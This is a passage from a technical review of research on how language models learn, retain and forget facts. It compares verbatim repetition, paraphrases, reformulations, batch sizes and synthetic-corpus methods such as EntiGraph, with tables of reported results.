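Chang and colleagues extended their fitted lines to estimate when the gains would disappear if they kept fading in this way. For copied sentences at the middle checkpoint, the estimate was about 105 billion tokens after the last exposure to identical passages and 234 billion after the last paraphrase. For reworded sentences, the estimates were 95 and 87 billion, so paraphrase gave no advantage there.

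If a fact came up less often than this, the model would forget it between appearances and never learn it, however long it trained. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval at which a model can still learn a fact the *learnability threshold*. They suggest that it explains why language models know so little about obscure subjects.

The specific estimates deserve little confidence because the measurements covered only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, and the estimates extrapolate to more than fifteen times that distance. Chang and colleagues caution that the real threshold may differ and probably varies with the type of fact.

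They also found that smaller batches shorten the threshold. When the batch size fell from 2,048 to 128, the threshold for copied sentences and identical passages at the middle checkpoint fell from 105 billion tokens to about 2.8 billion. Most of this drop occurs because the smaller batches require 16 times as many updates to cover the same number of tokens. Faster forgetting per update accounts for the rest, since the threshold also fell from about 25,000 updates to 11,000.

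Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested forgetting over a longer period. They pretrained models from scratch on web text into which they had inserted biographies, book passages and test questions, each up to 256 times. In one run, a model with 1 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, with all the insertions in the first quarter, and had not retained them by the end. This fits Chang and colleagues' estimates that a model of this size, after seeing identical passages, forgets sentences copied from them within 40 to 60 billion tokens. When the insertions came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run.

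Heavy repetition may have a more lasting effect. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted benchmark questions with their answers early in the training of a model with about 1.5 billion weights. Questions inserted 144 times still had a detectable effect roughly 150 billion tokens later. The evidence is mixed, however, because questions inserted only four times also seemed to have a lasting effect, while those inserted between 4 and 144 times did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed from the start.

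*LMEnt* (2025) followed a model with 1 billion weights through pretraining and concluded that how often a fact appeared did not by itself determine whether the model learned or forgot it. The paper suggests that when a fact first appears and how texts refer to its subject may also matter.

Staying above the threshold also does not mean that a model can answer questions. In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk had a small GPT-4.1 model paraphrase four of Chang and colleagues' passages 10,000 times each. While another model trained on the paraphrases, a program tested it on the facts every 1,000 steps and adjusted the number of paraphrases in the next stretch, aiming for a steady rise in the probability of the right answers. This took 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per passage. At a few hundred tokens per paraphrase, that is probably more than 10,000 exposures to each passage. The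 finished model answered 25% of the factual questions about the passages correctly. Saving the exposures for the end of training would probably have required fewer of them, and the experiment did not compare paraphrases with identical copies. Even so, the model received far more than ten exposures to each passage. Chang and colleagues measured the first small changes in probability and did not test whether the model could produce an answer.

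### Reformulations at equal tokens

Lee and colleagues asked what kind of text makes the best use of a fixed number of tokens. Their 36 documents were twelve computer science papers, twelve opinions from US federal appeals courts and twelve medical case reports. They continued pretraining OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights for 100 steps. Every batch combined general web text with text about all 36 documents, so the models had no steps between exposures in which to forget, whereas those in Chang and colleagues' experiment had 100.

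The experiment had four main conditions. In the first, the model trained only on the original documents. In the second, it cycled through each original and nine paraphrases. The third added reformulations to that cycle, and the fourth used only reformulations. Every condition had the same number of tokens about the documents, so the conditions without reformulations used extra copies, about two of each document per step in the originals-only condition.

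Lee and colleagues used two kinds of test items. Factual items closely followed individual sentences of the original, with enough added context to make sense alone. Inference items covered things that the document implied but did not state. For each kind, they measured the log-probability of the correct ending to a sentence and the accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Their main experiments used a batch size of 256. To get closer to real pretraining, they also resumed the 7-billion-parameter model from a late checkpoint at a batch size of 1,024, with its original data and training settings. Their sequences were twice as long as Chang and colleagues', so these larger batches contained as many tokens as the batches in that study. The results were as follows.

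| Training text | Factual: log-probability | Factual: multiple choice | Inference: log-probability | Inference: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | −16.30 | 34.3% | −14.79 | 41.3% |
| Originals only | −10.00 | 37.2% | −12.85 | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | −12.53 | 41.7% |
| The same, plus reformulations | −9.56 | 40.3% | −10.82 | 49.2% |
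| Reformulations only | −11.99 | 42.3% | −10.62 | 50.9% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference. The gap between 37.2% and 37.5% is about 14 of the 4,515 factual questions. Adding reformulations roughly doubled the improvement over the untrained model on those questions. On inference questions, originals and paraphrases barely improved accuracy, while reformulations raised it by 8 to 10 percentage points. The exact size of that gain is uncertain because there were only 322 inference questions.

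The model trained only on reformulations was the worst of the four at completing sentences close to the original, but the best at picking the right answer from a list. On the sentence completions, the right phrase's log-probability was 2 lower than after training on the originals, which made the phrase typically about seven times less probable. A developer who wants a model to reproduce the exact terms of a court opinion should therefore keep the opinion in the mixture. Copies of the opinion seem to be a poor use of tokens for teaching a model to recognize and apply its content.

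The model with 1 billion weights gained little from reformulations. The advantage appeared at 7 billion weights and grew with model size. Lee and colleagues also tried five other models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Adding reformulations to paraphrases raised factual accuracy by 1.2 to 3.3 points and inference accuracy by 0.3 to 5.9 points, depending on the model. Reformulations that people had written and posted online showed a similar pattern, but only two documents had enough of them to test.

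### Why reformulations might help

The question format can't account for most of the gain. Earlier practice with questions can make facts much easier to extract, and one of the three genres, forum posts, consisted of questions and answers. But when Lee and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on one genre at a time, it scored 39.8% on the factual questions after training on forum posts, 39.4% after textbook chapters and 38.8% after blog posts.

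The generator does not have to be a strong model. Across the eleven generator configurations that Lee and colleagues compared, factual accuracy ranged only from 38.5% to 40.5%, against 37.7% for paraphrases. The best result came from gpt-oss-20B, which had the least prior knowledge of the subjects, and the lowest came from GLM-5, a far larger model with much more. The generator was given the document and only needed to explain its contents. This might not hold for material that is too difficult for a weak generator.

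The amount of distinct text mattered more than the generator's knowledge. Generators that wrote more words tended to produce better results (a correlation of 0.68 across the eleven), presumably because the model then trained on fewer repeats. But less repetition alone doesn't seem to explain why reformulations teach more than paraphrases. By Lee and colleagues' counts, nine paraphrases of every document, together with the originals, contain about 2.2 million distinct tokens, yet they taught less than the original set of reformulations, which contains about 1.6 million.

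The order of the material is harder to rule out as an explanation. The paraphrasing model worked paragraph by paragraph and kept the section headings, so every paraphrase presented the material in the same order, whereas a textbook chapter or a forum answer selects ideas and rearranges them. With the biographies, new sentence orders helped considerably more than new wording. Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage of reformulations to conceptual variety, meaning different explanations and contexts for the same idea. That may be right, but some of the benefit could come from reordering alone, and paraphrases with shuffled paragraphs would have been a useful control.

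Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a related pattern with their fictional events. They wrote each event up as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, and also as a structured list of facts. They then continued training existing models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% web text. Models trained on the lists memorized them almost perfectly, but improved less on multiple-choice questions than models trained on the varied documents. The set of lists was much smaller, so models also saw it far more often, and the experiment can't separate the effect of format from the effect of repetition.

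Background knowledge may help too. Lee and colleagues replaced some of the text about the documents with textbook chapters on the ideas that a reader would need first. Compared with using the same tokens for more copies of the originals and paraphrases, this left inference about as good and made factual recall somewhat worse. This is surprising because the chapters left out the documents' own findings, which the replaced text had stated. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) also suggests that prior knowledge helps. In its experiments with updated facts, models made brief gains on people and places that were common in their earlier training data, and never learned some of the rare ones.

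### When paraphrasing helps

In their runs on six documents, Lee and colleagues did find that paraphrases helped at smaller batch sizes. With verbatim repetition and a batch size of 64, the 7-billion-parameter model's performance on inference sentences collapsed after about 20 exposures, as mentioned earlier. With paraphrases, it kept improving until about 40 exposures. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to *overfitting*, in which a model fits its training text ever more closely and becomes worse at everything else. Paraphrases delay this because the model has no single wording to fit.

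Larger batches had a similar effect without paraphrases. Training on the originals became more stable as batch size grew, and at a batch size of 256 its inference scores nearly matched those from training on paraphrases. Paraphrases help less when the larger batch already prevents overfitting. The comparison also used scores from the end of training, so part of the advantage of paraphrases at small batch sizes comes from the damage done by training on copies for too long. Stopping after 20 exposures would reduce that advantage.

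The benefit appeared only in models with 7 billion weights or more. At 1 billion weights, paraphrasing was slightly harmful. In the 7-billion model, the advantages of both paraphrases and reformulations grew with the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

Other experiments support the idea that repetition can help and then harm. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on the same documents for 100 epochs with a method that changes few of the weights. Its factual recall peaked after three to five epochs and then collapsed, while its predictions of the training text kept improving before leveling off. A developer watching only the training loss would have missed the collapse.

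It is less clear that the number of sequences in the batch is itself the cause. When six documents appear in every batch, a larger batch also makes them a smaller share of the training text, and Lee and colleagues' design can't separate the two effects. Kirchenbauer and colleagues varied the share directly. When fiction made up half or all of the training text, their models seemed only to memorize it verbatim. At 5%, the models also got better, for a time, at predicting related documents they had not trained on. This suggests that the amount of other text around a document matters in its own right.

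### Does batch size explain the disagreement?

Lee and colleagues use their result to reconcile Allen-Zhu and Li's study with that of Chang and colleagues, placing the two studies at opposite ends of the range of batch sizes. Several results don't fit this explanation.

They overstate the second study's result when they write that Chang and colleagues found "degraded" factual learning from paraphrasing. The immediate gains were smaller with paraphrases, but the two conditions ended at a similar level, and the 7-billion-parameter model usually forgot paraphrases a little more slowly. "No lasting advantage" would be a fairer summary.

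Chang and colleagues also ran their experiment at a batch size of 128, close to the 96 of the biography study. Paraphrased passages had resisted forgetting slightly better than repeated ones at a batch size of 2,048, but this advantage disappeared at 128. This suggests that small batches aren't enough to make paraphrase useful, and that the number and spacing of exposures matter at least as much as batch size. It doesn't refute Lee and colleagues' account of overfitting, since ten exposures spread over 1,000 steps may be too few to cause any.

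The biography study fits the explanation even less well. Lee and colleagues think large batches help because they mix in more general text, but the biography models trained only on biographies, so a larger batch would just have contained more biographies. Paraphrase was also slightly harmful in Lee and colleagues' model with 1 billion weights, yet varied biographies worked very well in a much smaller model with 124 million.

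Several other differences between the two studies could explain their results. The biography models were trained from scratch with hundreds of passes through the data, while OLMo was already well trained and was given each passage ten times. The biography test required exact answers, while Chang and colleagues measured only changes in probability. The best biographies also varied the order of sentences, while the paraphrases in the later studies mostly kept the same order.

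Wei and colleagues provide another counterexample. They used a batch size of 1,024 and inserted biographies built from a fixed template into the pretraining of a model with 8 billion weights. After only 16 identical copies of a biography, the model could fill in the person's details almost perfectly when the prompt included the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the name. A second model, trained on different paraphrases of each biography, was more accurate when given only the name of a person who had appeared many times. So paraphrase can help even with large batches, at least for biographies and name-only prompts.

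Paraphrase may therefore help in two ways. It can delay overfitting when a model trains on a few documents many times in quick succession, though this benefit shrinks when each batch contains plenty of other text. It can also stop a model from relying on the surrounding words to recall a fact. Larger batches would not necessarily provide this second benefit, and a test that keeps much of the original context could easily miss it. This account fits the biography studies, Lee and colleagues' small-batch results and the lack of a clear advantage after ten exposures, but nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would train the same model on the same documents while varying batch size, the share of general text and the number of exposures one at a time, and would measure recall of each fact with and without its original context.

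## Fine-tuning finished models on new facts

Developers who fine-tune a finished model on new facts often use small batches and little other text. Lee and colleagues' models overfitted to identical copies under similar conditions, so varied restatement should help more here than in pretraining. The most direct comparison confirms this by a wide margin. But models can also learn to answer questions about facts they memorized by rote, after a little training that connects those facts to questions.

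### One sentence or 24 examples

O'Neill and colleagues worked with 247 invented facts, including the one about zorvathine, and with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion weights. For each fact, one copy of the model trained repeatedly on a single sentence, presented in two fixed formats. Another copy trained on 24 varied examples. They then asked five types of question, along these lines:

| Type | Example | Answer needed for the strict grade |
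|---|---|---|
| Recall | When does zorvathine change from solid to liquid? | When it is colder than −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What does a temperature under −10 °C do to zorvathine? | It melts the metal |
| Application | How could someone turn a solid piece of zorvathine into liquid? | By cooling it to below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a vessel made of zorvathine hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid? | No, because the cold would melt the vessel |
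| Counterfactual | Ordinary metals stay solid when they get colder. What does zorvathine do? | It melts |

Under the lenient grade, a model only has to state the relevant fact, so it can pass the vessel question without saying what would happen to the vessel.

Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after training on the repeated sentence, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. This held for both model sizes and, in the smaller model, whether training changed all the weights or only a small added set (LoRA). Low accuracy under both grading methods would also produce a small gap, but the varied examples also led to higher strict accuracy on the last three types of question.

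When O'Neill and colleagues increased training on the repeated sentence from 24 updates to 192, the gap did not close. Accuracy stayed high on recall and paraphrase questions and showed no consistent improvement on the others. Control prompts that asked only for recall or restatement also closed most of the gap, so the varied examples did not succeed just because they included worked applications.

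A likely explanation is that the repeated sentence teaches the model to give one fixed reply. The model can reduce its training loss to almost nothing by producing that sentence whatever the question. Such a reply would often pass the lenient grade and fail the strict one. Varied examples require different answers to different prompts, so the model has to learn to make its answer depend on the question.

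### How later facts displace earlier ones

O'Neill and colleagues also taught the 4-billion-weight model twenty facts one after another, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. They then retested the first nineteen facts under strict grading, leaving out the counterfactual questions. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when trained on a repeated sentence for each fact, and 46% when trained on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the corresponding scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

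O'Neill and colleagues tested whether varied examples store a fact more durably than verbatim repetition. They taught each of 24 facts in both ways, then taught the model the same ten later facts, also in both ways. Strict accuracy on the original facts was as follows:

| How the model learned the original fact | Later facts: repeated sentence | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
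| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by an average of 37.6 points. Using them for the original fact changed that accuracy by −2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.2 to 4.1. So varied examples made training on new facts less damaging to old ones, but did not make a fact more resistant to forgetting.

The fixed-reply explanation fits this well. O'Neill and colleagues examined 327 wrong answers about facts that the model had completely failed to recall after repeated-sentence training. In 69% of them, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. It had apparently learned to bring up a recent fact whatever the question. But they acknowledge another possible explanation. Training on one repeated sentence moves the weights further than the same number of updates on varied examples, and larger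 changes generally cause more forgetting. They did not control for this, so some of the benefit of varied examples may come from smaller weight changes rather than from variety itself.

One experiment tested whether successive updates interfere because they change the weights in overlapping directions. A penalty that discouraged overlap reduced it by more than half, but accuracy on application and composition questions about earlier facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%.

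Varied prompts alone were not enough to preserve earlier facts. In distillation, one copy of the model has the fact in its prompt, and a second copy learns to match the first copy's predictions without seeing the fact. With the same 24 prompts, a second copy trained on answers written by the first later answered only 13% of questions about earlier facts correctly. When the second copy trained on its own answers, with the first copy supplying the target probabilities, it answered 27% or 31% correctly, depending on the details of the method. Direct training on varied questions and answers raised this to 46%.

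Facts left a trace even when the model could no longer answer any question about them. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact and measured how much of the original gain remained at the end, much as Chang and colleagues had done in pretraining. Across 54 cases in which the model failed every question after repeated-sentence training, a median of 69% of the gain remained. The model may therefore still have stored facts that it could not retrieve. This evidence is indirect, and O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the answers could be recovered. The later training sentences were also short statements about invented things, so training on them may have made all such sentences more probable, including the one being measured.

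Training on the varied examples also made the model worse at unrelated questions. After twenty facts, its accuracy on 100 such questions, mostly in mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Adding hundreds of facts this way would probably make a model much worse, even with good restatements.

### Making memorized facts usable

Wu and colleagues showed that rote repetition can be a useful first stage of training. They first trained models on invented facts written as triples, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a new token with no meaning. This token linked every child to a mother, and other tokens marked four other relations, such as book to author and country to capital. Each relation had 100 facts. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary prompts about some of the facts, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", and tested them on other facts and other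 wordings.

They report these results for the 100 facts about authors, using a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and a single wording in the second stage:

| Passes over the triples | Facts used in the second stage | Accuracy on triples | Accuracy on new wordings | Probability of the answer with new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 50 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
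| 10 | 50 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 50 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 75% | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 76% | 0.36 |

After eight training passes on one question about one book, the model could name who wrote most of the 100 books when asked in wordings it had not been trained on. This contradicts the idea that memorizing a fact verbatim makes it permanently hard to extract.

Deeper memorization also helped. The improvement from three passes to six is unsurprising, because after three passes the model had not yet memorized half of the triples. But between six and twenty passes, the probability of the right answer to a newly worded question rose from 0.41 to 0.69, even though accuracy on the triples was already perfect. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, also fine-tuned on one fact and one prompt, accuracy on new wordings was 44% after five passes over the triples and 81%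 after twenty.

These accuracies are closer to O'Neill and colleagues' lenient grade than to their strict one, because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the model's output. In one check across all five relations, the right answer appeared in 75% of outputs when the prompt was a properly worded question. When the prompt was the subject's name followed by irrelevant small talk, such as a question about the weather, it appeared in 26%, up from 3% before the second stage. Each subject had only one fact, so the model could often succeed by giving the associated name without interpreting the question. Still, the model did not ignore the question entirely, since the probability of giving the answer immediately was 0.18 after properly worded questions and close to zero after small talk.

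Wu and colleagues also found strong evidence that varied wording helps. When they skipped the triples and fine-tuned on ordinary prompts for all the facts, ten passes with one wording gave 52% accuracy, while the same number of exposures spread over ten wordings gave 91%. The ten wordings used about twice as many tokens, but more training on the single wording would probably not have helped, since accuracy had stopped rising after six passes. With the triples as a first stage, using the ten wordings for only half of the facts also gave 91%. As with the celebrity biographies, varied text about some facts made others extractable.

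Wu and colleagues' results may differ from O'Neill and colleagues' mainly because the two groups scheduled the training differently. Wu and colleagues' model trained on hundreds of triples in the same run, so it could predict the answers only by using the names. O'Neill and colleagues' model trained on one fact at a time, so it could succeed by always giving the same reply. Repetition seems much less harmful when the model trains on many facts together.

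Rote memorization was less useful for reasoning. Wu and colleagues had models memorize one set of facts and then learn a second, and asked questions that required combining a fact from each. Accuracy was 14% without the memorization stage, no higher with up to 15 memorization passes, and 36% with 20. It was 95% when both facts were in the prompt.

### Why the triples worked when fixed biographies failed

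One difference is that a triple's only clues to the answer are the name and the token, whereas a model could also use the other details in a fixed-order biography as shortcuts.

But a control experiment shows that removing such shortcuts is not enough. Wu and colleagues trained a model on names and answers without the token, as in "Gene Finley Cody Ross", so the answer followed the name even more directly. Yet fine-tuning on questions barely raised the probability of the right answer for the practiced wording, and did not raise it at all for new wordings.

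The token seems to matter because it gives all the facts of one kind a common label. Once the model has learned to treat a question about someone's mother like the token, it can apply this to every memorized pair. Changes in its internal states fit this explanation. During the second stage, the similarity between its state at the token and its state at the end of a newly worded question rose from 0.58 to 0.71, where 1 means the states point in the same direction. For irrelevant prompts, the similarity stayed at 0.50. This explanation resembles Xu and Chen's mathematical model, in which fine-tuning links the question format to the phrases used in pretraining.

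The label may also need to have no prior meaning. When Wu and colleagues replaced the token with an ordinary phrase and then fine-tuned on a second phrase, the model got worse at answering the first phrase and less accurate on other wordings. Real documents contain ordinary phrases, so memorizing them might be a poorer foundation than memorizing triples.

The other obvious difference is that Wu and colleagues started with models that already knew English, while Allen-Zhu and Li trained theirs from scratch. *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful test because it gave pretrained models a task close to the original biography task. The researchers continued training two models on one biography for each of 1,000 invented people, with five facts in a fixed order. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the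 people and tested them on the rest.

After fine-tuning on questions, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights gave exactly the right answer 89.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for Allen-Zhu and Li's small model. Even before that fine-tuning, the Llama 2 model scored 52.0% with one example question in its prompt. A Qwen 2 model with 1.5 billion weights scored 7.1% before fine-tuning and 52.8% after. The 52.8% figure is less certain, because the paper reports the same number elsewhere for a model first trained with the new method described below.

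So a pretrained model can often extract facts from fixed biographies, even though the other details could serve as shortcuts. Pretraining therefore explains more than the layout of the triples does. It may not explain everything, since 1,000 people are much easier to learn about than 100,000, and the models were also larger. A cleaner test would train a model from scratch on the triples and then ask it ordinary questions.

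### What repetition teaches about words

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) had earlier proposed in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that direct statements of a fact mostly teach a model which words occur together. A model trained on "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" might learn that "Copperton" is likely near "capital" and "Andoria", without learning how the two places are related.

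Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on invented countries, their capitals and the animals those cities are famous for. One version of the text stated every fact directly in ten different wordings, while the other stated facts only indirectly. For example, a passage might give three cities different colors and then state that the capital of Andoria is green. The reader has to match the colors to find the capital, and other cities appear near the country's name just as often as the right one.

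A simple test then compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". In the models trained on direct statements, the two probabilities were practically identical. In the smaller Llama model trained on indirect passages, the answer was about 30 times more probable without the "not" (taking their logarithms as natural ones). That model, which has 8 billion weights, also did far better on harder questions:

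| Test | Ten direct wordings | Indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed questions | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparing two facts using common sense | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Combining two new facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

A Llama model with 70 billion weights did no better at combining facts after training on the direct wordings, scoring 35.0%. Ten paraphrases were therefore enough for recall but not for reasoning, even in a large model. All ten put the country and its capital in the same sentence, so a model could learn the pair of names without learning much about the relation between them.

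This seems to conflict with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that recall and restatement prompts were enough to help a model apply a fact. However, their prompts asked for answers in various ways, while these paraphrases were plain statements. Their composition questions also combined one new fact with existing knowledge, such as the temperature of liquid nitrogen, while the hardest test in the table required two new facts.

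The indirect passages also gave the model practice in recalling one fact to find another. To predict that the capital of Andoria is green, it has to recall the capital and then its color. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this practice, and not from the absence of misleading word pairs. The benefit was smaller but still clear with real facts recently added to Wikipedia. Indirect passages raised the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on questions that combined several facts from 61.3% to 74.6%, while accuracy on simple questions stayed near 98%.

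To find out where the models stored what they had learned, Zhang, Li and Wu undid the effects of training one layer after another. Answers to simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers after training on direct statements, but on changes in the lowest third of layers after training on indirect passages. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third in both cases. This somewhat supports the idea that word associations and more flexible knowledge are separate, though the evidence comes from only 40 invented facts.

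### Substitutes for paraphrasing

Paraphrasing many documents with a model is expensive and may introduce errors, so several groups have looked for ways to get the same benefit from the original text.

Zhang, Li and Wu tried a method based on their findings about layers. They fine-tuned a model on direct statements, reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their earlier values, and fine-tuned it again on the same text. In the smaller Llama model, accuracy at combining two invented facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. The gain is useful and required no new text, but the resulting accuracy is far below the 92.5% reached with indirect passages.

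Zhu and colleagues changed only the formatting of their biographies. They put copies in quotation marks or brackets, added spaces or symbols at the start, and inserted extra spaces between words. They combined this with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights at which small changes would not make the loss much worse. If θ is the model's weights and L the training loss, it aims for

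min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) ]

Here ε is a small change to the weights and ρ is its maximum size. At each step, the method moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It then calculates a correction at that point and applies it to the original weights. The idea is that a solution tied to one exact string of text is fragile, and this procedure favors less fragile solutions.

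The table shows the share of the Qwen model's answers that were exactly correct before any fine-tuning on questions. All versions trained for the same number of steps.

| Training method | One wording | Three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.1% | 24.9% |
| Varied formatting | 24.3% | 54.9% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| Both | 43.2% | 74.9% |

Formatting changes alone helped about as much as two additional wordings. They probably worked by preventing the model from fitting one exact sequence of tokens. They can't have worked by removing the shortcuts in the biographies, because the facts still appeared in the same order. The benefit was much smaller after fine-tuning on questions, when the full method raised accuracy with one wording from 52.8% to 57.9%. So formatting changes and practice with questions seem to provide some of the same benefit. On articles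 about recent films, a more realistic test, the full method added at most 7.3 points.

Changing words at random is riskier. When Zhu and colleagues tried a standard technique that inserts, deletes and swaps words, accuracy fell from 7.1% to zero, presumably because it often corrupted the facts. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing random tokens in the model's input but keeping the original tokens as the right answers. The model therefore gets a different context on each pass without training to produce the errors.

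In *Latent Paraphrasing*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024) varied the model's internal states instead of the text. They added small networks to the model's early layers that randomly alter these states as it processes a sentence. They trained the networks so that the altered states for a sentence had a similar distribution to the model's states for real paraphrases of it. A developer can then use the same networks while fine-tuning on new documents and remove them afterward.

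On three sets of questions, this method gave accuracies of 72.5%, 84.5% and 68.4%, compared with 66.3%, 82.1% and 62.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with ten times as much additional text in the form of paraphrases gave 68.5%, 85.5% and 64.9%. The internal changes worked better than real paraphrases on two of the three sets, and combining them with paraphrases worked better still.

These tests were easy, however, because the training text consisted of short statements written to match the questions, such as "The Super Bowl 50 MVP was Von Miller." With full articles about events in 2024, the method raised accuracy only from 11.0% to 15.3%, and a simpler method that adds random noise to the input reached 15.4%. The trained networks did better than noise on a looser measure, the share of the right answer's words that the model produced (56.7% compared with 48.1%). But since random noise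 does about as well on exact answers, much of the benefit may come from preventing the model from fitting one exact text rather than from imitating paraphrases. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less accurate than retrieving relevant documents and putting them in the prompt.

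## Synthetic corpora made from small sets of documents

Random noise and altered formatting provide some of the benefits of restatement without any new text. In synthetic augmentation, a language model writes new training text from a small set of documents, sometimes hundreds of times as much as the originals contain. In the experiments below, models learned the least from repetition of the original documents. Paraphrases helped more but soon leveled off, while text that connected or reorganized the documents' contents kept helping for much longer.

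### What repeating real text is worth

The case for writing new text depends on how quickly repetition stops working. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this by training models with 23 to 361 million weights from scratch on web text, for between one and 16 passes. They compared repeated text with fresh text using a quantity they call *fresh-token equivalence*. Suppose a model makes several passes over U unique tokens, which comes to D tokens of training in total. Let U_eq be the amount of fresh text that would give a model of the same size the same loss in a single pass. The fresh-token equivalence is then

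η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

η is 1 if repeated tokens are as useful as fresh ones and 0 if they are useless. For example, four passes over 1 billion tokens give the model 1 billion fresh tokens and 3 billion repeated ones. If the resulting model is as good as one trained once on 3.4 billion fresh tokens, the 3 billion repeated tokens were as useful as 2.4 billion fresh ones, so η is 2.4/3, or 0.8.

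A second pass was nearly as good as fresh text, with η between 0.87 and 1.02. Further passes were worth less, especially when the model had little training for its size. With 5 training tokens per weight, eight passes brought η down to zero or below. With 300 tokens per weight, it was still about 0.65. Chai and Xiong estimate that η falls to one half after roughly

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where N is the number of weights. That is about four passes at 5 tokens per weight and ten at 300. Since η is an average over all the repeated tokens, the last of these passes is worth less than half.

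Repeating each portion of the text several times in a row before moving on to the next gave much worse results than making the same number of complete passes through the text.

When the amount of text is fixed, larger models reach their best performance after fewer passes over it. With 1 billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million weights did best after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion weights did best after about four. A developer with a few hundred documents has far less text relative to the model's size. For example, an 8-billion-weight model trained on 1.3 million tokens has about one unique token for every 6,000 weights, which is well outside the range that Chai and Xiong studied.

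*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) comes closer to this situation, training models of 134 and 336 million weights on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Loss on held-out text was lowest after about five passes. By the 32nd pass, it had risen so much that the models typically gave the right token about 15 times less probability than at the lowest point. Replacing random tokens in the input, the idea behind *KItCAT*, reduced this rise but did not prevent it.

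Both studies measured how well models predict held-out text, which is different from knowing facts. Fresh text introduces new facts, while a second pass gives the model another exposure to the old ones. Fresh text and a second pass could reduce the loss equally and still leave the model knowing different facts. A high η therefore doesn't mean that two passes are enough to learn what a document states.

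### How EntiGraph works

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, started from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They expanded these with a method called EntiGraph. A language model first reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts. The same model then receives the document again with two or three of these entities and writes about how they relate to each other in that document.

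The second step can produce a lot of text because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of entities. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets. Each combination directs the generator to a different part of the content, whereas a request for another paraphrase doesn't specify how the new text should differ.

Using GPT-4 as the generator, EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as the original documents contained. Yang and colleagues then continued pretraining Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, for two passes over this text mixed with some general web text. They tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the documents. The model could reason before answering but did not have the documents in its prompt. Accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22% with training and was still rising, with each doubling of the synthetic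 text adding about the same number of percentage points.

Training on the original documents did worse than no training, even after Yang and colleagues tuned the number of passes and the share of web text. They suggest that heavy training on such narrow text damaged the model's general abilities, and that each fact appeared in too few forms to be learned well. Either explanation would fit the overfitting in other experiments with few documents.

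Plain rephrasing also scaled poorly. The researchers had the generator rewrite the documents repeatedly, using three prompts for easy, medium and hard versions. They stopped at 38 million tokens because EntiGraph was already clearly ahead at that size and improving faster. The comparison is fair up to that point, but EntiGraph's 56.22% comes from 455 million tokens, twelve times as much text, and the researchers did not test paraphrases at that size.

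Without the documents, GPT-4 answered only 51.30% of the questions correctly, fewer than the Llama 3 model trained on its output. This suggests that the synthetic text did not only teach things GPT-4 already knew, which was a concern because GPT-4 is a much stronger model than Llama 3. A follow-up, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), replaced GPT-4 with a Llama model of the same size as the one being trained. Accuracy was lower but rose at the same rate, and at 334 million tokens it also exceeded GPT-4's score. This supports Lee and colleagues' finding that how much the generator knows matters little when it is given the document.

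Yang also tested whether EntiGraph's wording differed more from the source document's than the paraphrases' wording did. In the EntiGraph text, 0.24% of eight-token sequences also occurred in the source, compared with 0.51% in the paraphrases. Almost all of the wording was new in both cases, so new wording alone can't account for EntiGraph's advantage, which more likely comes from which ideas appear together.

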